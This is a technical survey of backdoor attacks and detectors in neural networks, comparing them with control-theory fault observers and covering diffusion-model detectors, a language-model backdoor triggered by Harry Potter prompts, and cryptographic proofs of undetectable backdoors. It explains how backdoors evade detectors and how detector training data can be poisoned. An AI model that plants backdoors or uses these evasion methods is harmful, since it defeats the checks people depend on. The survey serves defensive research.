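One of the test backdoors responded to prompts that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. These prompts averaged 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones on a version of the score that compares activation directions. Another backdoor required the user to both claim a federal affiliation and ask for a policy position. Its triggered prompts averaged only 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses averaged 3.7.

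The reference learns from the suspect, so its training prompts must not contain the trigger. Otherwise, the reference could learn the backdoor as normal behaviour, just as an observer's model can incorporate a fault that was present when engineers recorded the data.

### Too small, too large or either

A control fault can make a plant respond too weakly, as a worn actuator does, or too strongly. Either way, the residual moves away from zero, because the observer subtracts the correct response from the measured one. Most of the backdoor detectors measure the response without subtracting a correct one, and a trigger can move that response in either direction.

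UFID, the detector by Guan and colleagues, flags only responses that are too small, but IBA usually makes responses larger than normal. In Li and colleagues' comparison, UFID's AUROC against IBA was 13.7%.

Li and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether scaling the attention scores changes the response more for clean prompts or for triggered ones. They write that the change is typically smaller for clean prompts, but in their theorem the sign of the difference depends on the attack.

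The direction can also depend on the size of the perturbation. In *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) added noise to pictures of traffic signs and recorded how often a backdoored classifier kept its original label. The trigger was a subtle change spread over the whole picture. As the noise grew, the labels of clean pictures became steadily less stable, while those of triggered pictures became less stable and then more stable again. Fu and colleagues explain that some noise breaks the trigger but leaves the sign recognisable, so the label changes from the attacker's choice to the correct one.

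A defender who tried only one noise level could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which way triggers move the response. Fu and colleagues use 16 levels and learn the normal pattern from at most 30 clean images. The result also depends on which part of the input is perturbed, as Zhai and colleagues found when they masked different words in triggered prompts.

Testing for shifts in both directions, as SET does, makes a detector somewhat less sensitive. Suppose clean scores follow a bell curve and the defender accepts a false alarm rate of 5%. If a trigger shifts the score by two standard deviations in the expected direction, a one-sided test catches 64% of triggered prompts and a two-sided test catches 52%. If the shift goes the other way, the two-sided test still catches 52%, but the one-sided test catches about 0.01%. A defender who does not know the attack should therefore accept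 the small loss in sensitivity.

### Dormancy

The worn actuator from the earlier example adds $-0.2u$ to the estimation error, so any input other than zero has some effect on the residual. A backdoor has no effect until the trigger appears. An idealised backdoored model can be written as

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + b(x)\,h(x)$$

where $f_0$ is the clean model, $h$ is the attacker's change to the output, and $b(x)$ is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. If a defender takes a clean prompt and adds a perturbation $\delta$ that does not create the trigger, the response difference is

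$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = f_0(x+\delta) - f_0(x)$$

The clean model responds in exactly the same way. Neither a larger perturbation nor a trusted copy helps, because the two models agree on both inputs.

To test a model without a triggered input, the defender has to find the trigger. Suppose it is a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000. NaviT2I needed 1.2 seconds per prompt, and at that speed trying every token would take about 17 hours and trying every pair of tokens about 95 years. If the trigger is a sentence structure, as in IBA, the defender has no obvious list of candidates to try.

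In input-level detection, the attacker supplies the trigger. As long as the perturbation leaves the trigger intact, the test measures the response of $f_0 + h$. Fu and colleagues use this by cutting out the central part of an incoming picture and pasting it onto several clean ones. If that part contains the trigger, the model will probably give all the clean pictures the attacker's label.

Input-level detection is therefore the better match for an observer. An observer monitors a plant while it runs and detects faults that are affecting the measurements, and an input-level detector does the same for a backdoor that is affecting the current output. Model-level detection is closer to certifying that a plant will behave correctly under every input. Engineers can respond to an observer's alarm by repairing the plant, but a service that responds to a detector's alarm by rejecting the prompt is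 still running a backdoored model.

Real backdoors can be partly active without their exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues found that prompts close in meaning to the trigger also raised the residual, by an average of 3.7 standard deviations for near misses in the Harry Potter case. A defender could therefore find signs of a backdoor by testing a large collection of ordinary prompts. The researchers had a language model write 5,180 prompts in 518 groups without telling it about any backdoor. They did ask for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include such prompts. The method's success in practice depends on whether that is true.

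### A backdoored robot controller

A robot controlled by a neural network can have both a plant and a backdoor. In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) simulated a two-wheeled robot that patrols a shop and returns to a charging station. The controller receives the robot's position, heading and destination, and sets the speed of each wheel. They trained it to imitate a simple written control law, using about 100,000 records of that law steering the robot to 200 random destinations.

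The attacker adds a second, smaller network whose output, $m$, multiplies both wheel speeds. This network learned to output 1 everywhere except in a 20 cm by 20 cm square around the charger. Inside the square, one version outputs 0, which stops the robot, and another outputs 10, which makes it lurch forward.

An observer of the robot would not detect either attack. Younesi and colleagues did not test an observer, so this follows from how observers work. The observer takes the command sent to the wheels as its known input, and that command already includes the multiplier. In the first simulation, the robot stopped 8.9 centimetres from the charger. The command was close to zero, so an observer would predict almost no movement, and the sensors would measure almost none. With a multiplier of 10, the observer would predict a sudden acceleration, and the robot would accelerate as predicted. The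 residual would stay near zero both times because the wheels and sensors are working properly.

The monitor also needs a nominal controller. Let $\kappa(x_k, g)$ be the command that the written law would give for position and heading $x_k$ and destination $g$. If the neural network imitates the law exactly, the command and a second residual are

$$u_k = m_k\,\kappa(x_k, g), \qquad q_k = u_k - \kappa(x_k, g) = (m_k - 1)\,\kappa(x_k, g)$$

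The written law sets the forward speed to 0.2 times the distance ahead. If the robot was facing the charger when it stopped, the law would have set its speed to 1.8 centimetres per second, so the second residual would be −1.8. With a multiplier of 10, the residual would be 16 at the same spot. Behnia and colleagues' detector has a similar structure, since it compares the input that reaches the plant with the input a model of the controller would produce.

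The second residual scales with the nominal command, as the effect of a multiplicative fault does, so it shrinks as the robot slows down near the charger. The threshold must also allow for the neural controller's imperfect imitation of the written law. Over the test route, the neural controller's accumulated tracking error was 57.84, compared with 54.82 for the written law. Engineers would still have to measure how much the two commands differ near the charger.

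This monitor might even detect the second attack early. Younesi and colleagues report that outside the trigger zone, the multiplier deviated from normal by an average of 3.4% of its range in the training data. If that range runs from 1 to 10, the average deviation is about 0.3, which would change the wheel speeds by about 30%. Much of this deviation may occur just before the robot enters the zone.

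The robot is a convenient case because its nominal controller already exists. But if engineers trust that written control law, they could drive the robot with it and do without the neural network. Learned controllers are most useful for tasks that nobody can describe with a good written law, and for those tasks there may be nothing to compare the network with. This attack leaves another possible reference, because the attacker adds the second network after training. Comparing the controller with a saved copy of the original would expose the change.

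Engineers can also monitor a neural controller without a written control law. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses an observer that tracks upper and lower bounds on the state of a car under cruise control. From these bounds and the network's weights, the monitor calculates the range of commands the network could give, and it raises an alarm if the actual command falls outside that range. In a simulation, the tightest possible range revealed an actuator fault that a looser one missed.

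Their range of valid commands comes from the weights of the network in use. If those weights contained a backdoor, the range would include the attacker's command. Calculating the range from a trusted earlier version of the network would avoid this.

The command check also missed some faults outside the controller. When Lan and colleagues falsified the position reported by the car in front by up to 5 metres, the command stayed within its range. They detected the fault only by comparing the measured distance between the cars with the observer's prediction. A monitor therefore needs both checks, one for the plant and one for the controller.

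### Backdoors in the fault detector

A fault detector that learns from data can also have a backdoor. In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) attacked a detector for a water network with 7 storage tanks and 11 pumps. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings and then reconstructs them. It learns to reconstruct normal readings accurately, and the reconstruction error serves as the residual.

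The attacker looks for a combination of pump and valve states that never occurs in the training data, then adds records that pair this combination with normal sensor readings. The autoencoder learns to treat the combination as normal. Later, while damaging the plant, the attacker reports the same false combination to the detector, which keeps the residual low whatever the sensors read. With the best version of the attack, the detector caught only 19% of the anomalous records on average. Walita and colleagues report a drop in detection of 47.7 percentage points compared with anomalies that had no trigger.

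The covert attack described earlier also falsifies readings to hide damage, but it requires an accurate model of the plant, whereas Walita and colleagues' attack requires only access to the training data and a way to alter some reported values. An observer built from physical equations has no training data to poison. Even a simple list of impossible pump and valve combinations might stop this attack, if engineers wrote it from their knowledge of the equipment and not from the poisoned records.

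In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) planted a backdoor in a learned fault detector for a simulated power network. A second neural network learned to make small changes to the measurements that cause the detector to classify a fault as normal operation. The attack worked when the attacker had altered 10% of the training data, and became more effective as that share rose. On data without the trigger, the backdoored detector was 84% accurate and a clean one was 87% accurate, so an operator who had never seen the clean version would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

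Backdoor detectors that learn from clean prompts have the same weakness. For example, if an attacker slipped triggered prompts into SET's training set, SET might learn to place them inside the clean region.

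## Triggers that respond normally to perturbation

A detector that perturbs its input works only if the trigger changes the response to perturbation. An attacker may therefore try to build a backdoor whose response stays within the normal range. The model below, which is simplified for the comparison and does not come from the backdoor papers, shows when that is possible.

### A backdoor as a switch

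The previous section described a backdoored model as a clean model plus a change that the trigger turns on. Here $f(x)$ is the clean model's output, $g(x)$ is the output the attacker wants, and the change is the gap between them:

$$y(x) = f(x) + s(x)\,\big(g(x) - f(x)\big)$$

The switch $s(x)$ is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. If the defender adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an input $x$ that contains the trigger, a clean model's output changes by $f(x+\delta) - f(x)$, which is the nominal response.

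If the attacker's target is a constant $c$ and the trigger survives the perturbation, the response is

$$y(x+\delta) - y(x) = c - c = 0$$

This is too small, and it is the sign that UFID looks for. If the perturbation breaks the trigger instead, the output returns to that of the clean model:

$$y(x+\delta) - y(x) = \big[f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big] + \big[f(x) - g(x)\big]$$

The second bracket is a jump as large as the attacker's change to the output. NaviT2I masks one word at a time and checks for jumps like this.

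The attacker's best case is a target that differs from the clean output by a constant, $g(x) = f(x) + k$. If the trigger survives, the constant cancels:

$$y(x+\delta) - y(x) = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$$

The response is then exactly nominal, however large the perturbation. The table gives an example with $f(x) = 2x$, an input of 3 and a perturbation of 0.5.

| Model | Output before | Output after | Response | Gap from a trusted copy, before and after |
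|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Constant target of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4, 3 |
| Target of 10, trigger broken | 10 | 7 | −3 | 4, 0 |
| Clean output plus 4 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 4, 4 |

A defender with a trusted copy of $f$ would detect every one of these backdoors without perturbing the input. The constant offset is hidden only when the defender compares the suspect model with itself. In control terms, the offset is an additive fault, and in a linear plant a test input cannot make such a fault easier to detect.

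The offset also has to persist when the defender perturbs the input. A defender who masks each word in turn will eventually break a trigger made of particular words, and the output will then jump by $-k$. A trigger that consists of a sentence structure, like IBA's, may survive the loss of any one word.

BadT2I's added patch is fairly close to a constant offset. Wang and colleagues point out that the rest of the picture keeps its normal diversity, which weakens detectors that look for outputs that vary too little. The patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so that part of the image doesn't respond to perturbation. But if the patch covered a sixteenth of the picture and clean changes were spread evenly, the total squared change would fall by only about 6%. That total probably varies much more than this between ordinary prompts.

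### Why the linear theorem does not carry over

The constant offset cancels for the same reason as the attacks in Theorem 4.7 of Pasqualetti and colleagues, who proved that a test signal cannot affect whether undetectable attacks exist in a linear plant. Superposition guarantees that an attack on such a plant contributes the same amount whatever the test signal is, but nothing guarantees this for a neural network.

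Suppose the attacker adds 1 to the input of a function. If the function is $f(x) = 2x$, the output rises by 2 everywhere, so no perturbation can reveal the change. If it is $f(x) = x^2$, the output rises by $2x + 1$, which depends on the input. At $x = 3$, a perturbation of 0.5 changes the clean output by 3.25 and the altered output by 4.25.

A backdoor in the text encoder similarly changes the input to a highly nonlinear denoising network. Its effect on the image will usually depend on the rest of the prompt, so a test input might reveal the backdoor. But the attacker trains the network and may be able to restore a particular response to normal.

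The theorem also covers only tests that add a signal. SET scales the attention scores, which changes the network's computation, so the theorem would not rule out SET even if the network were linear.

### Matching one point or the whole curve

How hard it is to imitate a normal response depends on how much of the response the defender measures. Take one image position and two tokens, with a gap of $d$ between their attention scores and a gap of $\Delta v$ between their values. Scaling the scores by $\lambda$ shifts the output by

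$$\Delta v\,\big[\sigma(\lambda d) - \sigma(d)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose position A has a score gap of 2 and values of 0 and 1, while position B has a score gap of 1 and values of 0.1 and 1.168, a value gap of 1.068. Both positions have an unscaled output of 0.88 and a sensitivity of 0.21 to small changes in $\lambda$.

| Factor $\lambda$ | Shift at A | Shift at B |
|---|---|---|
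| 0.2 | −0.282 | −0.194 |
| 0.9 | −0.023 | −0.021 |
| 1.1 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.160 |
| 7 | 0.119 | 0.286 |

A defender who tried only factors of 0.9 and 1.1 could hardly tell A and B apart. At a factor of 7, far outside the range of SET's theorem, B moves 2.4 times as far as A.

In this small example, two extreme factors are enough to determine both the value gap and the score gap. A very large factor moves the output to the value of the better-matching token, and a factor near zero moves it to the plain average of both values. These two outputs are always $\Delta v/2$ apart, so their difference gives the value gap. The shift to either one then gives the score gap. A backdoor that responded normally at both extremes would have to leave both gaps unchanged. It could only add the same amount to both values, which is the constant offset again.

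SET measures much less than this. It squares the shifts, which discards their direction, then averages them over every token position in the caption, leaving 125 numbers per prompt. Very different changes inside the network could produce the same 125 numbers. The attacker doesn't need an exact match either, since the result only has to fall inside the region SET has learned for clean prompts.

Even so, a wider range of factors seems to help. In tests by Li and colleagues, SET's average AUROC was only 34.3% with five factors below 1, and it was highest with factors on both sides of 1. This is weak evidence because SET's results were so unstable.

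### Measuring several quantities at once

A defender can also measure more kinds of response. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NDDL, a detector that applies no test input. At each denoising step, NDDL computes 12 kinds of summary from the attention maps, the latent and the noise prediction, such as how concentrated the attention is and how much the latent has changed since the last step. A small neural network learns from clean prompts how these summaries normally change between steps. NDDL averages the network's prediction error over short windows (five steps by default) and flags a prompt if the largest average is too high.

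Of the detectors for diffusion models described so far, this one is closest to a parity equation, because it uses a model of normal behaviour to predict the next measurement from the last. This comparison is an interpretation, since Li and colleagues describe diffusion as a dynamical system but do not use an observer. The learned model still comes from the suspect network, not from a trusted copy.

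Combining the measurements made a striking difference against BadT2I:

| Measured quantities | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Latent | 59.5% |
| Attention | 62.3% |
| Noise prediction | 62.9% |
| Latent and noise prediction | 70.9% |
| Attention and noise prediction | 86.9% |
| Attention and latent | 88.8% |
| All three | 99.2% |

A detector can therefore catch a backdoor by considering the quantities together, even when each one looks almost normal separately. If an attacker matched only the attention maps, a detector could still use the other measurements to find the backdoor.

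The paper also shows how large a deviation has to be before detection is certain. Let $\eta$ be the largest error that the learned model makes on a normal step, and let $\delta_t$ now stand for the deviation that the backdoor adds at step $t$. The triangle inequality gives

$$R_{\text{clean}} \leq \eta, \qquad R_{\text{triggered}} \geq \|\delta_t\| - \eta$$

where $R$ is the size of the prediction error. The two ranges are sure to be separate only if $\|\delta_t\| > 2\eta$. A smaller deviation may still show, but it can also hide in the model's error, just as a slightly worn actuator can hide in the noise.

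### Responding like a different prompt

NDDL assumes that a trigger disturbs the steps of the denoising process. A trigger could instead start the model on a path that would be normal for some other prompt, so every later step would also be normal. Similarly, in control theory, an attack is undetectable if a healthy plant with a different starting state could have produced the same readings.

EvilEdit comes close to this in principle. It changes the cross-attention matrices so that a phrase such as "beautiful cat" produces the keys and values of the attacker's target, for example a zebra. If the edit were perfect, "a beautiful cat on a sofa" would run through the model exactly as "a zebra on a sofa" runs through a clean one:

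$$g(x) = f(x')$$

where $x'$ is the prompt with the object replaced. A perturbation that left the trigger intact would then produce an ordinary response to an ordinary prompt. A detector that checks only whether the response falls in the clean range would have nothing to find. Masking "beautiful" should still turn the zebra back into a cat, which is a suspiciously large effect for one adjective.

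The attack can also be detected from the prompt, which specifies a cat. BlackMirror checks the objects in the image against those in the prompt, a crude substitute for a trusted copy of the model. In tests by its developers, Li and colleagues, it reached an F1 score of 85.7% against EvilEdit, compared with 68.9% for NaviT2I and 60.9% for UFID. NaviT2I scored lower even though it has full access to the network, while BlackMirror has access only to images.

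Rickrolling should be another good test of this idea, because it leaves the denoising network unmodified and alters only the text embeddings that reach it. NDDL detected it with an AUROC of 98.1%, although it would have found nothing unusual if the altered embeddings were indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The embeddings may not be quite normal. Alternatively, if every trigger leads to the same hidden prompt, and that prompt is harder to predict than average, all the triggered runs will score slightly high. Running the hidden prompt through a clean model would show which explanation is right.

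### How well the detectors find IBA and EvilEdit

IBA imitates normal behaviour more fully than the other attacks do. It matches the attention maps of clean prompts, which directly challenges T2IShield, a 2024 detector that looks for trigger words that make other words' attention maps resemble their own. One version of T2IShield, FTT, applies a threshold to an overall measure of the maps' structure, and the other, CDA, analyses the correlations between the maps.

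Li and colleagues tested these and five other detectors on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

| Detector | IBA, AUROC | IBA, accuracy | EvilEdit, AUROC | EvilEdit, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield-CDA | 5.5% | 49.2% | 45.0% | 49.7% |
| UFID | 13.7% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 51.8% |
| T2IShield-FTT | 40.9% | 40.1% | 36.3% | 42.4% |
| NaviT2I | 54.9% | 52.1% | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| DAA-I | 72.1% | 46.8% | 79.1% | 73.1% |
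| DAA-S | 78.3% | 48.6% | 76.6% | 65.0% |
| SET | 92.9% | 64.9% | 83.4% | 65.1% |

If IBA's triggers responded normally, every AUROC in its column would be close to 50%, but only NaviT2I's is. T2IShield-CDA would reach 94.5% with its scores reversed, so its measurement separates triggered from clean inputs slightly better than SET's does. However, its rule treats the triggered side as safe. UFID has the same problem. IBA's triggers have overshot the normal range, so thresholds on both sides of that range would probably catch many of them.

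Some of this separation may come from grammar rather than the backdoor, because IBA's triggered prompts share a rare sentence structure. The simplest check would be to run the same prompts through the original Stable Diffusion. If T2IShield-CDA still scored about 5.5%, or SET about 92.9%, that detector would only be recognising the sentence structure.

IBA also appeared before SET, and its attacker matched attention maps, not the response to scaling. Li and colleagues report no test against an attacker who trained a backdoor to evade SET, so the 92.9% is weak evidence of how SET would perform against one.

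The results for EvilEdit depend heavily on the set-up. NaviT2I's AUROC was 70.8% in this test but 95.5% in the NDDL paper, where NDDL itself reached 98.6%. The NDDL paper's test used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts for image generators. The gap between the two tests is larger than the gap between most of the detectors, so NDDL's 98.6% cannot be compared with SET's 83.4%. The NDDL paper does not test IBA.

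One reason for EvilEdit's low scores may be that it often fails. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, its trigger produced the target only 46.8% of the time. Imagine a detector that caught every successful trigger and treated the failures like clean prompts. Its AUROC would be

$$0.468 \times 100\% + 0.532 \times 50\% = 73.4\%$$

TNC-Detect scored 80.4%, better than this imaginary detector. It must also have reacted to some of the failures, or to the subject of the prompts, since every triggered prompt mentioned dogs and no clean one did. A low AUROC against an unreliable attack therefore doesn't prove that the attack is well hidden.

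### Why the accuracy is so much lower

Against IBA, SET's accuracy was much lower than its AUROC because its threshold is based on clean prompts alone. Clean prompts show the range of normal responses, but not where an unknown attack's responses begin.

SET's results on the other attacks suggest that its errors on IBA were mostly missed triggers. Its accuracy was at least 96.9% against Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I. Because there were equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, it wrongly flagged at most 6.2% of the clean ones. If its false alarm rate was similar for IBA, an accuracy of 64.9% means that it caught only 30% to 36% of the triggered prompts. Most of the triggered prompts scored higher than a typical clean prompt but still fell inside the clean region.

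A better threshold exists, and if both groups of scores followed bell curves with the same spread, the best threshold would be about 85% accurate. But the defender would have to accept false alarms on 15% of clean prompts, and would need triggered prompts to find that threshold.

DAA-S is a more extreme case. Its AUROC of 78.3% shows that its scores contain useful information about IBA, but its accuracy was 48.6%, which in practice is no better than random guessing.

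### Attackers who know about TNC-Detect

IBA does not target most of the detectors in the table. TNC-Detect checks for unusually large differences between the noise predictions at adjacent steps. Wang and colleagues tested TNC-Detect in three situations meant to defeat it.

In one test, the attacker trained the backdoored model to keep adjacent predictions close together. The more weight the attacker gave this goal, the worse TNC-Detect performed. But image quality also fell sharply, with and without the trigger, so a user who checked the model would probably reject it.

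This result is encouraging for the defender, but the attacker in this test pushed the step-to-step changes in the model's predictions towards zero instead of towards their normal size in a clean model. Forcing a model to be unnaturally steady could easily damage its images. The test doesn't show how much an attacker would damage the images by matching a clean model's normal changes.

In another test, the backdoor worked every time at every guidance scale tried, so an attacker could switch among those scales without making it less reliable. TNC-Detect needs a clean baseline from the same scale, so the auditor has to know which scale the service used. An auditor who depends on the service's own logs has to trust that they record the scale correctly.

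The remaining test concerned timing. TNC-Detect monitors only the first 60% of the denoising process, so an attacker might try to confine the backdoor to the rest. Wang and colleagues trained BadT2I backdoors on one part of the process at a time:

| Part of the process with the backdoor | Attack success | Detection accuracy, one-token trigger | Detection accuracy, sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
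| Last 40%, unmonitored | 0% | not applicable | not applicable |
| First 60%, monitored | 100% | 93.5% | 94.2% |

The late backdoor failed completely. Wang and colleagues explain that the early steps determine the content of the image and the late ones only refine its texture. This agrees with the theorem by Zhai and colleagues that a prompt's influence shrinks as the noise disappears.

This is the most convincing of the three results, because the attacker's difficulty comes from how diffusion models work and not from a particular choice of training. But both backdoors in the test added a patch to the image. A backdoor that changed only fine texture, such as the grain of a photograph, might not need the early steps, and nobody appears to have tested one against TNC-Detect. A backdoor can evade a detector with a narrower window by acting outside that window, as the DreamBooth backdoor did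 with NaviT2I, which checks only the first step.

### What hiding costs the attacker

Guan and colleagues concluded from their own test that an attacker could evade UFID only by ruining the attack, and the first TNC-Detect test suggests the same. IBA is the counterexample. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who designed it, IBA nearly always produced its target and kept normal image quality despite matching the attention maps.

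The attacker's trade-off probably also depends on the target, since an attack that changes one object or adds a small patch already leaves most of the response normal. Such an attack can still do serious damage, for example if the patch is a false logo or the changed object makes an image offensive.

Evading several detectors at once should be harder than evading one. IBA looked normal under NaviT2I but not under SET, and its UFID scores were abnormal in the unexpected direction. A defender could run all three, with UFID flagging scores that are either too high or too low, but this would cause more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean prompts and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 14%.

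An attacker who uses a backdoor repeatedly also has to escape detection every time. If SET detects a third of IBA's triggers, and detections are independent, the chance that it misses ten in a row is below 2%. Detections may not be independent, because similar prompts could all fall inside the clean region.

Wang and colleagues' repair method, TNC-Detox, can remove a backdoor starting from a single correctly flagged prompt. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt that keep the original wording and add details around it. The suspect model and a reference model each generate images from these versions, and the suspect model then trains briefly on the steps where its noise predictions looked abnormal. This takes about three minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

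| Backdoor | Attack success before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 100% | 0% |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100% | 0% |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% | 2% |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% |

The repair slightly worsened image quality on clean prompts for BadT2I and EvilEdit. It also requires a reference model that behaves normally on the flagged prompt. This can be a different model from the suspect model, and Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4 to repair the larger SDXL. They suggest that someone look at a few of the reference model's images first, and comparing these with the suspect model's images should also help identify false alarms.

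They did not try the repair on IBA, and it might not work there. Adding details before and after a prompt preserves a trigger word but can change the sentence's structure. The longer prompts might then no longer set off the backdoor, and the training would have nothing to correct.

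## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

The attackers in the previous section tried to evade particular detectors, and a better detector might still have caught them. Cryptographers have proved that, for some models, an attacker can evade every detector at once, including ones that nobody has invented yet, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as most cryptographers believe.

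### What "undetectable" means

The proofs rely on computational indistinguishability, which means that no practical test can tell two sources apart from their samples. Here the sources are an honest training procedure and an attacker's version of it. Training involves random choices, so each source can produce many different models. A test $A$ receives one model from either source and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Its advantage is

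$$\big|\Pr[A(h_{\text{backdoored}})=1]-\Pr[A(h_{\text{honest}})=1]\big|$$

If half of all models had a backdoor, a test with an advantage of 0.02 would be right at most 51% of the time. The sources are indistinguishable if every test that runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage. A test runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some power of $n$, a number that sets the security level. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other such power as $n$ grows.

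*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines two versions of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it by querying the model. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true when the test also uses the model's full description, including every weight.

These backdoors are more flexible than a fixed trigger phrase. The attacker keeps a secret key and can use it to turn any input into a triggered one with a small change. In the paper's example, an outside company sells a bank a loan-approval model, then charges applicants for tiny edits to their forms that guarantee approval.

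### The 2022 theorems

Goldwasser and colleagues proved three main results:

| Model | Defender's access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Full description and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random network with one hidden layer of ReLU units | Full description and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |

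A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on such functions. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, and some new encryption standards rely on them. Sparse PCA here means detecting slightly raised variance along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Random Fourier features are a learning method that passes the input through a layer of random cosine functions and trains only the layer after it.

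The first result uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which this model differs from the original. Someone who reads the model's description may still notice the signature check, so the theorem establishes only black-box undetectability.

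The other two results hide the backdoor from white-box inspection, but the triggers are easy to copy. An attacker activates the random Fourier features backdoor by adding the same secret vector to any input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the vector and reuse it. With the signature-based backdoor, seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one.

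These theorems rule out model-level detection for the models they cover. They apply to any efficient test, including one that perturbs clean inputs and measures the response. They also rule out finding the trigger by any efficient search, which the earlier argument about dormancy did not.

A client can still prevent the white-box attacks by supplying the random numbers for training and having the company prove that it used them. This works because the attacker follows the honest training algorithm exactly and tampers only with its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs take far more resources than ordinary training, and that the defence is much harder to arrange when the client also depends on the company's expertise.

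### Extensions to larger networks

The white-box theorems of 2022 cover only networks with one hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended them to neural networks of any depth, with triggers that an observer cannot copy. The theorem assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. It also assumes that honest companies scramble their networks before releasing them, for example to protect trade secrets. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical, and known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use.

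In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues proved that, if sparse PCA is computationally hard, backdoors can be planted in ordinary image classifiers (pre-trained convolutional networks and Vision Transformers) and remain undetectable even to someone with full, white-box access to the model. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 against these backdoors, which would mean about 56% accuracy if half the models were backdoored.

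The theorem compares the backdoored model with a clean model whose weights have random noise added. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that normal training does not produce such models. A defender who knows what normally trained weights look like might notice the noise, but the noise alone would not prove that there was a backdoor. Eggen and colleagues built their own backdoors in trained ResNet and Vision Transformer classifiers, but only conjecture that these are undetectable. They also point out that the 2022 theorem for ReLU networks is weaker than the usual cryptographic standard, because a test's advantage shrinks towards zero but is not negligible.

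The random Fourier features backdoor is simple enough to build. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements it with ordinary numerical libraries, except for the part that links it to lattice problems. The backdoor may give the attacker little extra power. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to manipulate the same model.

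### Testing an input that contains the trigger

All of these theorems concern a defender who must find the backdoor without seeing a triggered input. An input-level detector receives a triggered input as soon as the attacker uses the backdoor. A signature is a fragile trigger because changing a single bit almost certainly makes it invalid.

If a signature takes up 500 bits of the input and a small perturbation flips each bit with probability 1%, the signature survives only 0.7% of the time. When it doesn't survive, the model returns to its normal output. This is the sudden jump that the switch model predicts when a perturbation breaks the trigger. A defender could use the perturbation to disable the backdoor or to reveal it.

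Signatures are just as fragile in practice. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) put them into the least significant bits of an image's pixels. Changing a pixel's brightness by one level out of 255 flips such a bit, so ordinary image compression would probably destroy the trigger. A defender with white-box access may not need to perturb anything, because once they find the signature check in the model, they can run it on every input.

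But the attacker can make a signature much less fragile with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the original can be recovered after some bits change. In the example, storing each bit five times and taking a majority vote raises the survival rate from 0.7% to 99.5%. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly note that a slight modification lets their signature backdoor withstand noise much smaller than the change the attacker makes to the input.

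They also prove what a defender can achieve by adding noise when the model runs. The defender evaluates the suspect model $h$ at many noisy copies of the input and averages the results:

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb E\,[h(x+t)], \qquad t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

For outputs between −1 and 1, the averaged model satisfies

$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|, \qquad \mathrm{error}(\bar h)\le\mathrm{error}(h)+2L\sigma\sqrt d$$

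The first inequality limits how much a small trigger can change the output, and it holds for any model, even one built maliciously. The second limits the loss of accuracy. It requires the correct answer to change by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the $d$-dimensional inputs to be spread evenly over some region.

For an input of 10,000 numbers, a model with an average error of 0.1, $L = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 1$, the error after averaging could be as high as 0.3. The theorem guarantees that a trigger that moves the input by at most 0.065 cannot change the output by more than 0.25. A standard bound on overlapping Gaussians increases this distance to about 0.31, but changing a single number by 1 would still exceed it. More noise would protect against larger triggers but reduce accuracy, and an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can choose a trigger large enough to exceed the protected distance.

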